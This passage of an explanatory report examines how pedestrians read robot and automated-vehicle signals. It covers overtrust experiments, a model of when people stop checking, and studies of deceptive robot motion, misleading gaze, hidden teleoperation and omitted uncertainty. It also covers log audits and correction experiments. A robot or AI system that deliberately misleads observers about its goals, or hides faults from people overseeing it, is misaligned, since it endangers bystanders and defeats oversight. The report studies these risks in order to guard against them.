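The standard applies to autonomous systems in general and does not prescribe a particular lamp, colour or sound, so two robots with the same grade for bystanders could communicate in completely different ways. It is best understood as a standard for disclosure, including disclosure of status, rather than for live signals of intent or fault. A notice explaining what a robot does and what it records would inform somebody who stopped to read it, but would not help a person with two seconds to judge whether the robot will enter the road.

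ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. It lists people's lack of awareness of a robot as a separate hazard. For example, a quiet robot might come up behind somebody, and a sound could reduce the risk by making its presence known. Such a sound is closest to a status signal, and it serves anyone nearby, including people who do not use the robot. The standard also lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, which the manufacturer is meant to reduce through the robot's design rather than by relying on a passer-by to notice the mistake. ISO later began a revision to cover service robots more broadly.

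Manufacturers can have robots certified to UL 3300, a North American product-safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals mainly with physical dangers such as fire, electric shock and moving parts, so it protects untrained people without relying on them to read the robot's intent or recognise a fault. For most bystanders, designing a robot so that it cannot crush a foot is better than having it warn them of the danger.

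ISO 4448 is the series of standards most directly relevant to delivery robots because it covers mobile robots in public areas such as pavements. Its first part, published in 2024, is a technical report that describes the subject but sets no requirements. It does not require manufacturers to signal a turn, a stop at a kerb or a fault, and two delivery companies on the same street can follow it while using the same flashing light to mean different things. Rules for these signals would belong in the further parts that ISO planned, whose topics include how the robots should behave and communicate around pedestrians.

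## When people follow the signal instead of the vehicle

Even when a standard gives a signal the same meaning on every vehicle, the signal can still be wrong. Marcus and colleagues found that correct signals make people feel safer near a vehicle, but to learn whether people would notice a wrong one, researchers have to make the signal fail.

### A light that came on while the car kept going

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind that researchers still cite. The experiment, from the University of Leeds and Delft University of Technology, involved 60 students and university employees aged 18 to 35. Each walked about in a room-sized simulator showing a single-lane city street. In each of 50 trials, an automated car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h, and the participant decided whether to cross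 in front of it.

The car had a pulsing white light band around its top edges and grille. People in pilot tests had sometimes overlooked the band, so the researchers made it brighter. Participants read in the consent form that the car was yielding if the light was on, and might or might not yield if it was off. The light followed this rule in all of the first 36 trials. The car yielded with the light on in 18 of them, yielded with the light off in six, and drove past with the light off in 12. Half of the participants saw the light come on one second before the car began to brake, and the other half one second after.

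In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the crossing point 2.8 seconds later. Almost everyone had walked to the edge of the road and stopped. Some people set off as soon as the light came on, and a few of these saw that the car was not slowing and stepped back. When the car passed, 19 of 53 people were in the road (36%, although the paper's summary gives 35%). The car hit those who were more than a metre into the road.

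The count is out of 53 because the researchers excluded seven people who had stepped out in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield. These people often walked straight in front of the car, and sometimes under it, which the researchers considered unrealistic. The results were generally the same when all 60 people were included. Of the remaining 53, only four had been in the road during any of the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past without a light, so the light seems to have led people to step out who would otherwise have waited. The size of the effect is less certain, because with 53 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

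Kaleefathullah and colleagues call this behaviour misuse, meaning that people relied on automation uncritically, without recognising its limits or monitoring it. That term is a little harsh on the participants, who had read that the light meant the car was yielding. They had also seen it come on correctly 19 times, including once in practice. By itself that record was weak evidence, since a signal that is wrong 15% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right 19 times in a row. They may have trusted the light more because of the written explanation than because of their experience.

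In the failure trials, people rated their trust in the vehicle at about 2 out of 10 and the risk at about 8. They clearly recognised that something had gone wrong, but a third of them realised too late for it to help. Once the light was accurate again, the ratings recovered almost immediately, though not completely. People who were used to the early light trusted the vehicle less than they had before the failure, and both groups stepped out later than before.

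After 12 more ordinary trials, the light failed again. This time, five of the 25 people used to the late light were in the road when the car passed, compared with none of the 28 used to the early light. The researchers had expected the early light to cause more misuse. They suggest that people with the early light had learned to wait briefly, see the car slow down and still cross in good time. With the late light, waiting would have used up most of the time the signal saved. This explanation is plausible, but the difference comes from only five people, and the researchers want to see the result replicated.

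### Smaller studies and a contrary result

A year earlier, *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) had reported that no participant followed a wrong signal into the road. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, wore a virtual-reality headset and walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked the way. A banknote in the road gave them another reason to step out. The approaching car displayed a green walking figure if it would yield and a yellow hand if it would not. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth of 12 trials, and all nine stayed on the pavement.

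This result comes from too few people to contradict the one from Leeds. Only about half of the nine saw the dangerous error, a green figure on a car that kept going. If each of them had a 35% chance of stepping out, there would still be a 12% to 18% chance that none of these four or five people did. The rest saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. They waited too, and told the experimenter it was because of the hand. So they also followed the signal instead of the vehicle, but their mistake was safe.

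Trust recovered by the next trial here as well. When Holländer and colleagues asked afterwards whether the car had behaved as expected, seven of the nine people who had seen the fault said yes, and none of them mentioned a mistake to the experimenter. People can evidently hesitate in front of a faulty vehicle without seeing the fault as something to report.

Older people may be slower to lose trust in a faulty signal. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over. A light in the windscreen indicated whether the car would let them cross. It was right in the first 18 trials and wrong in six of the next 18. Average trust fell from 5.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, which was appropriate given the errors. But the older participants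 trusted the signal more throughout, and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the faults.

Hensch and colleagues suggest that older people may have found it harder to remember how often the signal had failed over a block of 18 trials, but they did not test memory. They also reported only ratings, not how many people would have crossed. If the difference in trust carries over to behaviour, it would be important because older pedestrians take longer to get out of the way and suffer worse injuries.

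*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online study of 149 people that also tested a light band that falsely signalled yielding. People felt safer with this signal than with a steady light or no light, even though the vehicle did not yield. Lau and colleagues also describe a contrary result from Dey and colleagues, who found that when a car's motion contradicted its light, people based their willingness to cross mainly on the motion. This is compatible with the Leeds result, since nearly two-thirds of the people there stayed out of the road, but a minority who follow the light can still be a serious safety problem.

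### Slowing down for somebody else

In Leeds, the light was wrong because the car never slowed down. A signal can also mislead people even when it is right about the vehicle. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested a common case, in which a car slows down for traffic lights just beyond where a pedestrian wants to cross.

Thirty people aged 20 to 36 wore a headset and stood beside a virtual street, with a queue at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. In 72 of the 90 trials the second car stopped for the participant, and in the other 18 it drove past to join the queue. The car either had no signal, flashed its headlights or showed a slowly pulsing blue-green light band. Both signals always started when the car began to slow. Nobody explained the signals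 to participants, but British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let somebody go first, although the official rules do not allow this.

Lee and colleagues excluded one person, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials where it was joining the queue. They paid special attention to crossings that began when the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, because its intent was hardest to judge at those distances.

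| Signal | Crossed at these distances when the car was yielding | Crossed at these distances when it was joining the queue | Collisions in 174 trials with the car joining the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

People could partly tell from the motion whether the car was slowing for them or to join a queue, since they crossed about twice as often when it was yielding. They could do this even though, after one second of braking, a yielding car was only about 3 km/h slower than one joining the queue. Flashing headlights made people more willing to cross in both situations, including when the car was joining the queue and crossing was dangerous.

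The 14 collisions involved only five people, so the habits of one or two of them could have affected the totals considerably. Thirteen happened in the first two of three blocks of trials, and people became more cautious about the headlights as the experiment went on. This suggests that they learned, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few collisions to prove it.

The unexplained light band made almost no difference to when people crossed, but in Leeds a similar band with an explanation led a third of people to step into the road. Lee and colleagues conclude that people rely on a striking signal if they already know what it means, whether from instructions or long experience. A signal that nobody understands is useless but fairly harmless, and making it clear brings both the benefits and the overtrust.

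More recent evidence suggests that the same problem occurs between lanes. In the two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, a yielding car's truthful sign misled some people about the other lane, and those people were more likely to have a serious conflict there, meaning that a car missed them by a very short time.

### Why a reliable signal removes the check

Somebody who can see a car has a way to test its signal, which is to wait and see whether the car slows down. This takes time. In the Leeds simulator, one second of braking took the car from 48 km/h to between 37 and 40 km/h, so a pedestrian probably had to wait about that long to be sure. A simple model compares the cost of waiting with the risk of not waiting. Let p be the chance that the signal is wrong, H the harm from following a wrong signal, and c the cost of checking. Someone who weighs these up will stop checking when

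p · H < c

As the signal becomes more reliable, p shrinks until the check no longer seems worth making.

With realistic values, a pedestrian should stop checking the vehicle only when the signal is almost never wrong. Suppose a pedestrian would wait a month to avoid a serious injury. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so a one-second check is worthwhile if the signal is wrong more than once in 2.6 million times. By this reckoning, skipping the check is a mistake when the signal fails once in 10,000 times.

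But pedestrians do not know p and have to estimate it from experience, so a signal's good record causes them to trust it too much. Someone who has seen 500 truthful signals and no false ones cannot tell a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in ten million. If she rounds it down to zero, she will see no reason to spend even a little effort on checking. She will seldom find out that she is wrong, because even at a rate of one in 10,000, a person who crosses in front of these cars five times a day would meet a false signal only about once in five and a half years.

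Some evidence from ordinary traffic fits the model. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sheppard and colleagues that compared drivers in Britain with drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are often unreliable. When judging what other vehicles would do, the Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how the vehicles moved, while the British drivers relied heavily on the indicators.

Even a small failure rate adds up over many crossings. If a signal is wrong once in 10,000 crossings, a million crossings will include 100 wrong signals. If 35% of people follow them, as in Leeds, 35 people will end up in front of a moving car. The table compares this with two other failure rates, using invented figures for the share of people who follow the signal.

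| Failure rate | Wrong signals in a million crossings | Share of people who follow them | People in front of a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

In this example, the first tenfold improvement in the signal's reliability puts slightly more people in danger, because the share who follow it grows more than tenfold. The next improvement puts fewer people in danger, even though everyone has stopped checking. Overtrust can therefore cancel out the benefit of a better signal only temporarily, because the share of followers cannot exceed 100%. This does not justify keeping signals unreliable so that people stay alert.

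The model's implications are less encouraging for oversight on behalf of others. A pedestrian who checks a car before crossing protects herself. If the woman with the dog checks whether a delivery robot is really stopping at the kerb, she mostly benefits the people in the approaching car and the robot's owner. The harm she weighs in deciding whether to check is smaller, so she has reason to stop checking sooner.

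People may also follow a signal without weighing anything up. Lau and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that distinguishes careful consideration of the available information from a quick response to a simple, striking cue. On a busy street, a bright light could attract a pedestrian's attention before they have thought about whether to check it. The Leeds result fits this explanation too, because the researchers had made the light hard to miss. An experiment that varied brightness and reliability separately could help distinguish the two explanations. If brightness matters most, a dimmer light might reduce overtrust, whereas the checking model predicts no difference as long as people still notice the light.

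### From the simulator to the street

The 35% figure comes from one simulator and could be too high or too low for a real street. The most obvious reason it might be too high is that a simulated car cannot hurt anyone, which puts H close to zero in the checking model and makes skipping the check sensible. The seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars in Leeds show that some participants did not treat the danger as real, and some of the other 53 may have felt the same way to a lesser degree. The simulator also had no sound, and some participants complained about the picture quality, so the car's motion was harder to judge than it would be outdoors.

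The instructions probably raised the figure as well, because participants signed a form that explained the light. Real pedestrians get no such explanation, and Kaleefathullah and colleagues acknowledge that untrained people might overlook the light.

Other differences, though, could make pedestrians on a real street more likely to follow a wrong signal. Participants in Leeds had only one lane and one car to think about, while a pedestrian on a street may be late for work or talking to a child. The participants were all young, and older people may trust signals more. They had also used the light for less than an hour. Hensch and colleagues cite a study by Faas and colleagues in which trust in an external interface kept rising over three sessions in three weeks. After several years of accurate signals, the share of people who follow a wrong one could therefore be higher than 35%.

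The virtual car also did nothing to avoid the people in front of it. A real car might brake in an emergency, so 35 people in front of a moving car would not necessarily mean 35 injuries. The experiment shows that a substantial minority of people can follow a clear signal even when the car's motion contradicts it, but a city could not use the rate it found to predict casualties.

### Possible remedies

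Researchers most often recommend education. Holländer and colleagues want road users to learn how to interpret external signals and to remember that technology can fail. Kaleefathullah and colleagues would teach people that a light may be meant for another pedestrian or apply to a crossing further down the road. None of these experiments tested whether such lessons work.

The checking model suggests that the content of the lesson matters. Telling people that a signal fails once in 10,000 times is honest, but many of them would take it as a reason not to check. Teaching them that the car may be slowing for somebody else is more promising, because they can confirm it for themselves. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the car slowed for somebody else in one trial out of five, and people became more careful. Education will still miss many tourists, small children and other passers-by, so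 a design that depends on the lesson for safety is not safe for bystanders.

Another proposal is to switch the light on later, so that people see the car slowing before they see the signal. The Leeds experiment gives this little support. At the first failure, 36% of people were in the road both among those used to the early light and among those used to the late one. At the second failure, people used to the late light did worse. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction at the first failure. The failing light also came on at the same distance for everyone, so the experiment compared the habits that early and late lights create and did not test how people respond to a wrong signal that comes late. A later light does give up much of the advance notice that makes a signal useful.

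Engineers could instead connect the light to the brakes, like an ordinary brake lamp, so that it comes on only when the car is slowing. This would have prevented the failure in Leeds, and it seems the best of these remedies for a light that does not match what the vehicle is doing. But it does not help when the car is slowing for someone else. Lee and colleagues tested almost this arrangement, with signals that came on only when braking began, and flashing headlights still led to 11 collisions.

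A better choice of signal might reduce that remaining problem. Flashing headlights mean "go ahead" to many British pedestrians, so they are a poor way to show that a car is slowing down. A lamp that people associate only with braking would leave them to work out whom the car is braking for. The blue-green band caused no measurable increase in collisions, but it did not help people cross either. If people came to read the band as an invitation to cross, it could become as persuasive as the headlights. A light that came on only after the car had stopped would be harder to misread, but many people already wait for the car to stop before they cross, even without a signal.

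Kaleefathullah and colleagues also point to automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on what pedestrians believe. It could protect someone who steps out because of a light meant for another person, if the car detects her early enough. But if the signal was wrong because the car's sensors had failed, the same fault could prevent the car from detecting her and braking.

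## Motion and signals that mislead

In the Leeds experiment, the light was wrong because the researchers had staged a malfunction. A robot can also mislead people when all of its parts work as designed. Engineers normally use the observer model to find paths that make the robot's true goal obvious, but the same mathematics can find paths that make a false goal obvious.

In the two-goal example, the robot is heading for (1, 4), and the other possible goal is (−1, 4). When the robot went by way of (1, 1), the modelled watcher gave the true goal a probability of 0.95 at that point. If it goes by way of (−1, 1) instead, she gives the wrong goal a probability of about 0.95 there. This path is about 22% longer than the straight line, compared with 7% for the legible path. The watcher favours the wrong goal for the first 64% of the trip. If the distances are in metres and the robot moves at one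 metre per second, she then has 1.8 seconds before it arrives.

Nobody has to intend this. A robot steering round a parked bicycle could take the same path and mislead her just as much.

### How people mislead with motion, and who falls for it

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied motion that tricks an observer into believing a robot is not heading for its actual goal. Their longer paper, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven studies. In the first, six people and a professional animator drew misleading paths for a moving dot. In 67% of cases, the six people exaggerated the dot's motion towards a wrong goal. In another 14% they switched back and forth between goals, and in about 5% they kept the dot between the two for as long as possible.

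In an online study, 234 people each watched part of one path and guessed the goal. A participant's path, the animator's path and a computed one all fooled more people than a straight line did. Viewers saw through the computed path sooner, and near the end 65% of them recognised its true goal. The participant's path, which hovered around the wrong goal first, was still fooling people at that stage.

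A further study with 313 people compared three strategies for misleading viewers. Exaggerated motion fooled the most people, but the results for ambiguous motion are more worrying for oversight because they show that people do not always notice when they lack the information they need. A dot moving straight up the middle gave no information about its goal. Many viewers were unsure where it was going, but a surprisingly large number felt confident that it was "clearly" heading for one side.

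Dragan and colleagues also tested a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. When the arm finally turned towards its true target, some viewers found another reason for the turn, for instance that the robot was only adjusting the angle of its hand.

In the last study, 51 people faced a misleading dot six times and saw after each guess where it went. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the sixth, because people could learn that a dot that always feinted left was going right. A mixture of misleading and honest paths fooled people most often overall, because the honest rounds gave them a reason to keep believing what they saw. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) likewise found that a simulated robot with varied tactics could deceive people over several encounters. Most passers-by have little chance to learn this way, because they encounter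 the robot only once and often leave before they can see where it went.

Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a robot arm to find out how deception affects people's opinion of a robot. Each player tried to guess which bottle the arm would take and grab that bottle first. After two honest practice rounds, the arm made a misleading reach. Players then rated it a better adversary but less trustworthy. One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

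The robot's perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The paper's discussion describes this increase as significant, but it was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis (p = 0.11), and with 12 people it could easily be due to chance.

Only seven of the 12 participants thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Two of the others thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the robot had to move that way, for example because it "had to stretch its arm out". A bystander who explains away a robot's movements like this will overlook faults as well as deception. To recognise a misleading path as it happens, a bystander would have to know the robot's real destination, or at least which routes its body and the obstacles allow.

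### A driver nobody can see

A teleoperated robot can mislead people about its abilities even if none of its movements are deceptive. Someone who watches it move smoothly through a crowd may credit its software with the remote operator's skill.

Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, tested whether people can tell if a robot video contains teleoperation. In the experiment, 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States each watched 12 videos. Without any explanation, they judged correctly 52.4% of the time, little better than chance. They judged 64.7% of the teleoperated videos correctly but only 44.6% of the others, which suggests that they leaned towards answering "teleoperated" whatever they saw.

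Other participants saw a text with each video that said whether it contained teleoperation or computer-generated images. Accuracy on teleoperation rose by only 2.9 percentage points, so either many people did not read the text or they did not believe it. The text also reduced overestimates of where the robots could work by 1.6 percentage points, from 43.5%. Nakajima concludes that undisclosed teleoperation and computer-generated images distort the public's view of robots. The experiment supports this, but it also suggests that labels would correct only a small part of the distortion. Labels are still worth adding because they take almost no effort.

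The same confusion occurs on the street. In the field study by Yu and colleagues, two hidden researchers controlled the delivery robot. One drove it, while the other listened to passers-by over a video call and chose the replies on the robot's screen. When the robot moved off after somebody told it to go ahead, one onlooker said, "Oh, it understands!" Four people said they had helped the robot partly because they thought doing so would train its algorithm. A few suspected a test and looked around for whoever was in charge.

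They were right to be suspicious, but looking around for the operator works only if the operator is nearby. Otherwise, a bystander would need to know where the robot's commands come from, and she cannot tell that from how it moves. She would also need to know when control switches between the operator and the software. If an operator steers the robot through the crowd and the software takes over at the kerb, she cannot predict from what she has just seen whether the robot will stop.

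### Eyes that do not see

Designers have a good reason to give robots eyes. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied hallway encounters with 36 people in person and 233 online, and found that people generally preferred a robot to look at them when its path crossed theirs. *Humans Can’t Resist Robot Eyes* (Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler, 2022) found that even abstract robot eyes shift people's attention by reflex. This can do harm if the eyes point the wrong way. In an experiment in *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Friebe, Malinovská and colleagues, 2022), people reacted more slowly when a robot looked at the wrong target.

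A robot's eyes may have no connection to its sensors. Hessels and Fang (2026), in *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics*, point out that a robot can look one way while sensing another, and that people who are uncertain tend to assume they are being looked at. People feel looked at by a real pair of eyes only inside a cone about 4 to 9 degrees wide. At three metres, the cone is between 20 and 50 centimetres across, narrow enough to single out one pedestrian. But a face on a flat screen seems to look at everybody in front of it, so the woman with the dog and a cyclist several metres to her left could both conclude that the robot had seen them.

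Hessels and Fang limit their argument to humanlike robots, so two painted dots on a knee-high box may have a weaker effect. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that also used realistic humanoids. People were far more likely to see the robots with eyes as capable of independent action and emotion.

Philosophers disagree about whether such features are deceptive. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robot deception:

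- **External state deception** gives a false impression of the world outside the robot.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals one that it has.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the worst kind and calls it a form of betrayal, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being can do or feel. An observer should not conclude from painted eyes that a robot can see, but she can check them against the rest of its behaviour, such as whether its gaze follows her. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) disagree and count efforts to create an illusion of mental life in robots as deception.

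The public seems to share Danaher's view of hidden abilities but not of superficial ones. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three stories. On a scale from −100 to 100, average approval was −75 for a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest and −39 for a robot that complained of aches it could not feel.

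Nobody was in physical danger in either story. For a pedestrian, falsely suggesting an ability may be more serious than hiding one, because a hidden camera invades her privacy but a robot that only appears to see her can run into her. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that superficial state deception can lead people to overestimate a robot and trust it too much. Lookalike turquoise lamps carry the same risk.

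Danaher's remedy of checking one cue against others needs more time than a bystander usually has. To recognize immediately that a robot's eyes are misleading, she would have to know where the sensors point and whether the software has registered her. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank designs on four levels of such deception. They place delivery robots on the lowest level, provided the robots do not speak or otherwise present themselves as humanlike. On the next level up, a robot may have humanlike features if it keeps reminding people that it is a machine. But the woman at the kerb already knows it is a machine, and the reminder would not tell her whether it has detected the car.

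### A true arrow that leaves something out

A display can mislead people even if everything it shows is true. Suppose an arrow correctly shows that a delivery robot is about to cross the road. The arrow looks the same whether the robot's software estimates a 99.9% chance that the road is clear or only an 80% chance (both figures are invented). If the estimates are accurate, the robot would meet traffic about once in 1,000 crossings of the first kind and about 200 times in 1,000 of the second.

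Yu and colleagues observe that the uncertainty of urban robots "always remains hidden" from bystanders. Companies may fear that showing it would make their robots look incompetent, but this fear may be exaggerated. One passer-by who saw the researchers' prototype disliked the idea and said that robots should be "right on or off", but 13 of the people interviewed described the encounter positively.

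Whether leaving information out of a robot's signal counts as deception depends on the purpose. Danaher discusses "paltering", distracting somebody with an irrelevant truth, and counts a signal as deceptive only if it serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or a third party's. An engineer who leaves out a percentage because nobody could read it in two seconds is not deceiving anyone, but a company that leaves it out to make the robot look more capable may be. Information may also be missing because the software has not detected its own fault.

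All three produce the same arrow. To detect the omission, a bystander would have to know how sure the software was, whether it had registered a fault, and what the display would have shown in that case. Even a warning light for low confidence would help her only if she knew it existed.

### Games, security and consent

Some deception by robots seems harmless or even useful. Feints are part of many sports, and a robot opponent that never feinted would be dull. Dragan and colleagues also mention physical therapy, where misleading feedback can get patients to push harder. Danaher says several researchers think robots may need some ability to deceive to fit into human society, because people rely on tact and white lies. In Rosero and colleagues' third story, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. Average approval was 23 on the same scale, although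 opinions varied widely.

Even playful deception can make people trust a robot less. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that copied street vendors who repeatedly offer a cone and snatch it away. Ninety people received a cone both with and without the teasing. They enjoyed the teasing version more and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but also as much less reliable and less safe. Longer teasing did not change the ratings, and people who managed to grab the cone felt no safer than those who did not. Kim and colleagues recommend such tricks for entertainment, but expect the loss of trust to be unacceptable where safety matters, as in transport.

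The people in that experiment could at least see that the robot was teasing them, and someone who plays against a robot has accepted that it may feint. A passer-by has not agreed to be misled, may never discover the trick, and could step into the robot's way because of it.

Security is a harder case because secrecy protects people. If a patrol robot makes it obvious which door it will check next, a burglar can choose another. But a path that misleads the burglar also misleads every pedestrian who sees it. One answer is for the robot to check the doors in an unpredictable order but indicate truthfully before each turn, which hides its destination without hiding its next manoeuvre. Danaher thinks that lies about the outside world should meet the same standards whether a robot or a human tells them. A similar standard works well here. A human guard driving a van may keep the route secret but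 may not indicate left and then turn right, and the same rule can apply to the robot.

*RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, proposes giving deceptive robots small tell-tale behaviours modelled on the involuntary signs people show when they lie. This might work with students who play with the same robot for an hour, the kind of setting in which the researchers plan to test it, but it would do little for a stranger. The paper reports that individual signs of lying are unreliable even in humans, and a company that wanted to mislead the public would be very unlikely to install such signs in its robots.

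### Comparing displays with logs

An auditor with access to a robot's records can check things that bystanders cannot, but only if the robot logs its plans, what it detected and what it displayed, all with accurate times.

| Misleading cue | Records to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Path towards a false goal | Selected goal, path driven, obstacles present | The path suggests another goal for longer than the obstacles explain |
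| False arrow or text | Planned manoeuvre, display | The display shows a stop while the plan is to continue |
| Hidden teleoperation | Operator's commands, the company's public statements | A robot advertised as autonomous is following an operator's commands |
| Eyes that seem to see | Direction of the displayed gaze, people detected | The eyes turn to someone whom the software has not registered |
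| Omitted doubt or fault | Confidence estimates, fault messages, display | The same plain arrow appears whether confidence is high or low |

The auditor can check paths with the observer model that made the deception possible. Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to generate deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and so avoid misleading people by accident. In the two-goal example, the auditor would calculate the probability of the logged goal at each moment and find that it stayed below one half for the first 64% of the trip. The auditor would then check whether a parked bicycle explained the detour. The result should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic penalty, because observer models predict real people's judgments only roughly.

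Logs also make it possible to find problems too rare for a passer-by to notice. Suppose a fleet approaches 10,000 kerbs in a week and the display doesn't match the plan at five of them. Someone who watches three of those approaches has about a 0.15% chance of seeing a mismatch, while a program that compares the display and plan records can find all five. An auditor can also test whether the software's confidence is justified. If it began 1,000 crossings with 90% confidence that the road was clear, about 100 should have met traffic. If 150 did, the software was overconfident.

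These checks come too late to help the woman at the kerb, but they could lead the company to correct the display before someone else meets the robot. They also depend on accurate records. The company that runs the robot usually controls its logs, and a log may record what the software told the display to show, not what appeared. An auditor should therefore film some of the robots from the pavement, without warning the operator, and compare the film with the logs. If the film shows an arrow pointing left where the log records one pointing right, either the display or the log is wrong, and the company has to explain which.

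## Whether people who can read a robot correct it better

An audit can fix a misleading display before the next passer-by sees it, but someone has to stop a fault in progress immediately. Using readable intent for oversight assumes that people who see sooner where a robot is going will correct it sooner or more accurately. A few laboratory experiments have tested this assumption.

### The Yale correction experiment

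In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm at Yale University as it placed 64 coloured shapes. Each shape belonged in the hole of the same colour. Participants could push the arm at any time to guide it to the right place. Beforehand, an experimenter showed them one placement that needed no correction and one that did, and they practised on two more.

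The researchers varied how good the robot was and how it moved. The good robot was programmed to succeed in 75% of placements and the poor one in 25%. Half of the programmed failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes but ended near the right one. The robot moved legibly, predictably or illegibly (heading first towards holes it was not going to use). Ten people supervised each of the six combinations. To keep them trying, the researchers said that the robot was learning from their corrections and that their pay depended on its success. In fact, it followed a fixed script, and everybody received the full bonus.

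A supervisor can make two kinds of mistake. The missed correction rate is the share of intended failures that a person let through, and the unnecessary correction rate is the share of intended successes that a person interrupted. The paper reports these averages:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary corrections missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections made | 2.0% | 9.8% |

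The way the robot moved had no significant effect on either rate. Even motion designed to hide the robot's goal did not make people measurably less accurate.

The effect of competence surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people would trust the good robot too much and miss more of its failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a good robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections supports this. When the motion was legible, people corrected the good robot with an average of 16% of its path left, and the poor one with 4% left. When the motion was predictable, the averages were 14% and 5%.

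A simpler explanation for the late corrections is that people were saving effort. Someone who has to correct three placements out of four can let the arm carry the shape most of the way and push it only at the end.

### A problem with the missed corrections

The missed correction rates do not fit the paper's other figures. Thirty people supervised the poor robot, so it intended to fail in 1,440 placements and to succeed in 480. If the supervisors had missed 11.3% of the failures and interrupted 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but an appendix counts 1,411. The table repeats this calculation for both robots, first with the missed rates as reported and then with the two rates swapped.

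| | Corrections counted | Expected from the reported rates | Expected if the missed rates are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor robot | 1,411 | 1,287 | 1,409 |
| Good robot | 539 | 608 | 567 |

The swapped rates fit better for both robots, and almost exactly for the poor one. The reported missed rates also imply that about 26% of the poor robot's uncorrected placements were really failures, and about 1% of the good robot's, but the paper gives 4.1% and 7.1%. Swapping the missed rates would give about 8% and 4%, close to the published figures in reverse order. The labels on both measures may therefore be the wrong way round. Only the original data could settle this, and until somebody checks them, it is unsafe to conclude that people miss more of a poor robot's mistakes.

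The labels matter because they change the explanation. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell a fault from a sound action from how readily they intervene. The first of these, called sensitivity, is

d′ = z(share of faults corrected) − z(share of sound actions corrected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who intervenes at random has a d′ of 0.

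With the rates as reported, d′ is about 3.3 for the poor robot and 3.2 for the good one, so people could tell faults from sound actions about equally well. They were more ready to intervene with the good robot, as the researchers suggest. If the two robots' miss rates are swapped, d′ is about 4.0 for the poor robot and 2.5 for the good one, while people's readiness to intervene is nearly the same for both. That would mean they were worse at recognising the good robot's faults, perhaps because they saw only 16 of them instead of 48. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but the same four percentages can support either account, depending on which miss rate belongs to which robot.

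### Why legible motion made no measurable difference

The experiment found no effect of legibility. That result does not depend on those labels, but it is weak evidence that no effect exists. Each style of motion had only 20 participants, ten with each robot, and people differed a lot. The experiment therefore had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two styles only if the difference was at least around seven percentage points. The average miss rate was about 7%, so legible motion would have had to prevent nearly every miss to have that chance of being detected. If it had halved the misses, the experiment would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting the effect.

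The task also limited how much legible motion could help. In half of the failures, the robot was going to put a shape down just beside the right hole, and even a perfectly legible path would have looked like a path to that hole until near the end. Legibility could help mainly in the other half, when the robot was heading for the wrong colour.

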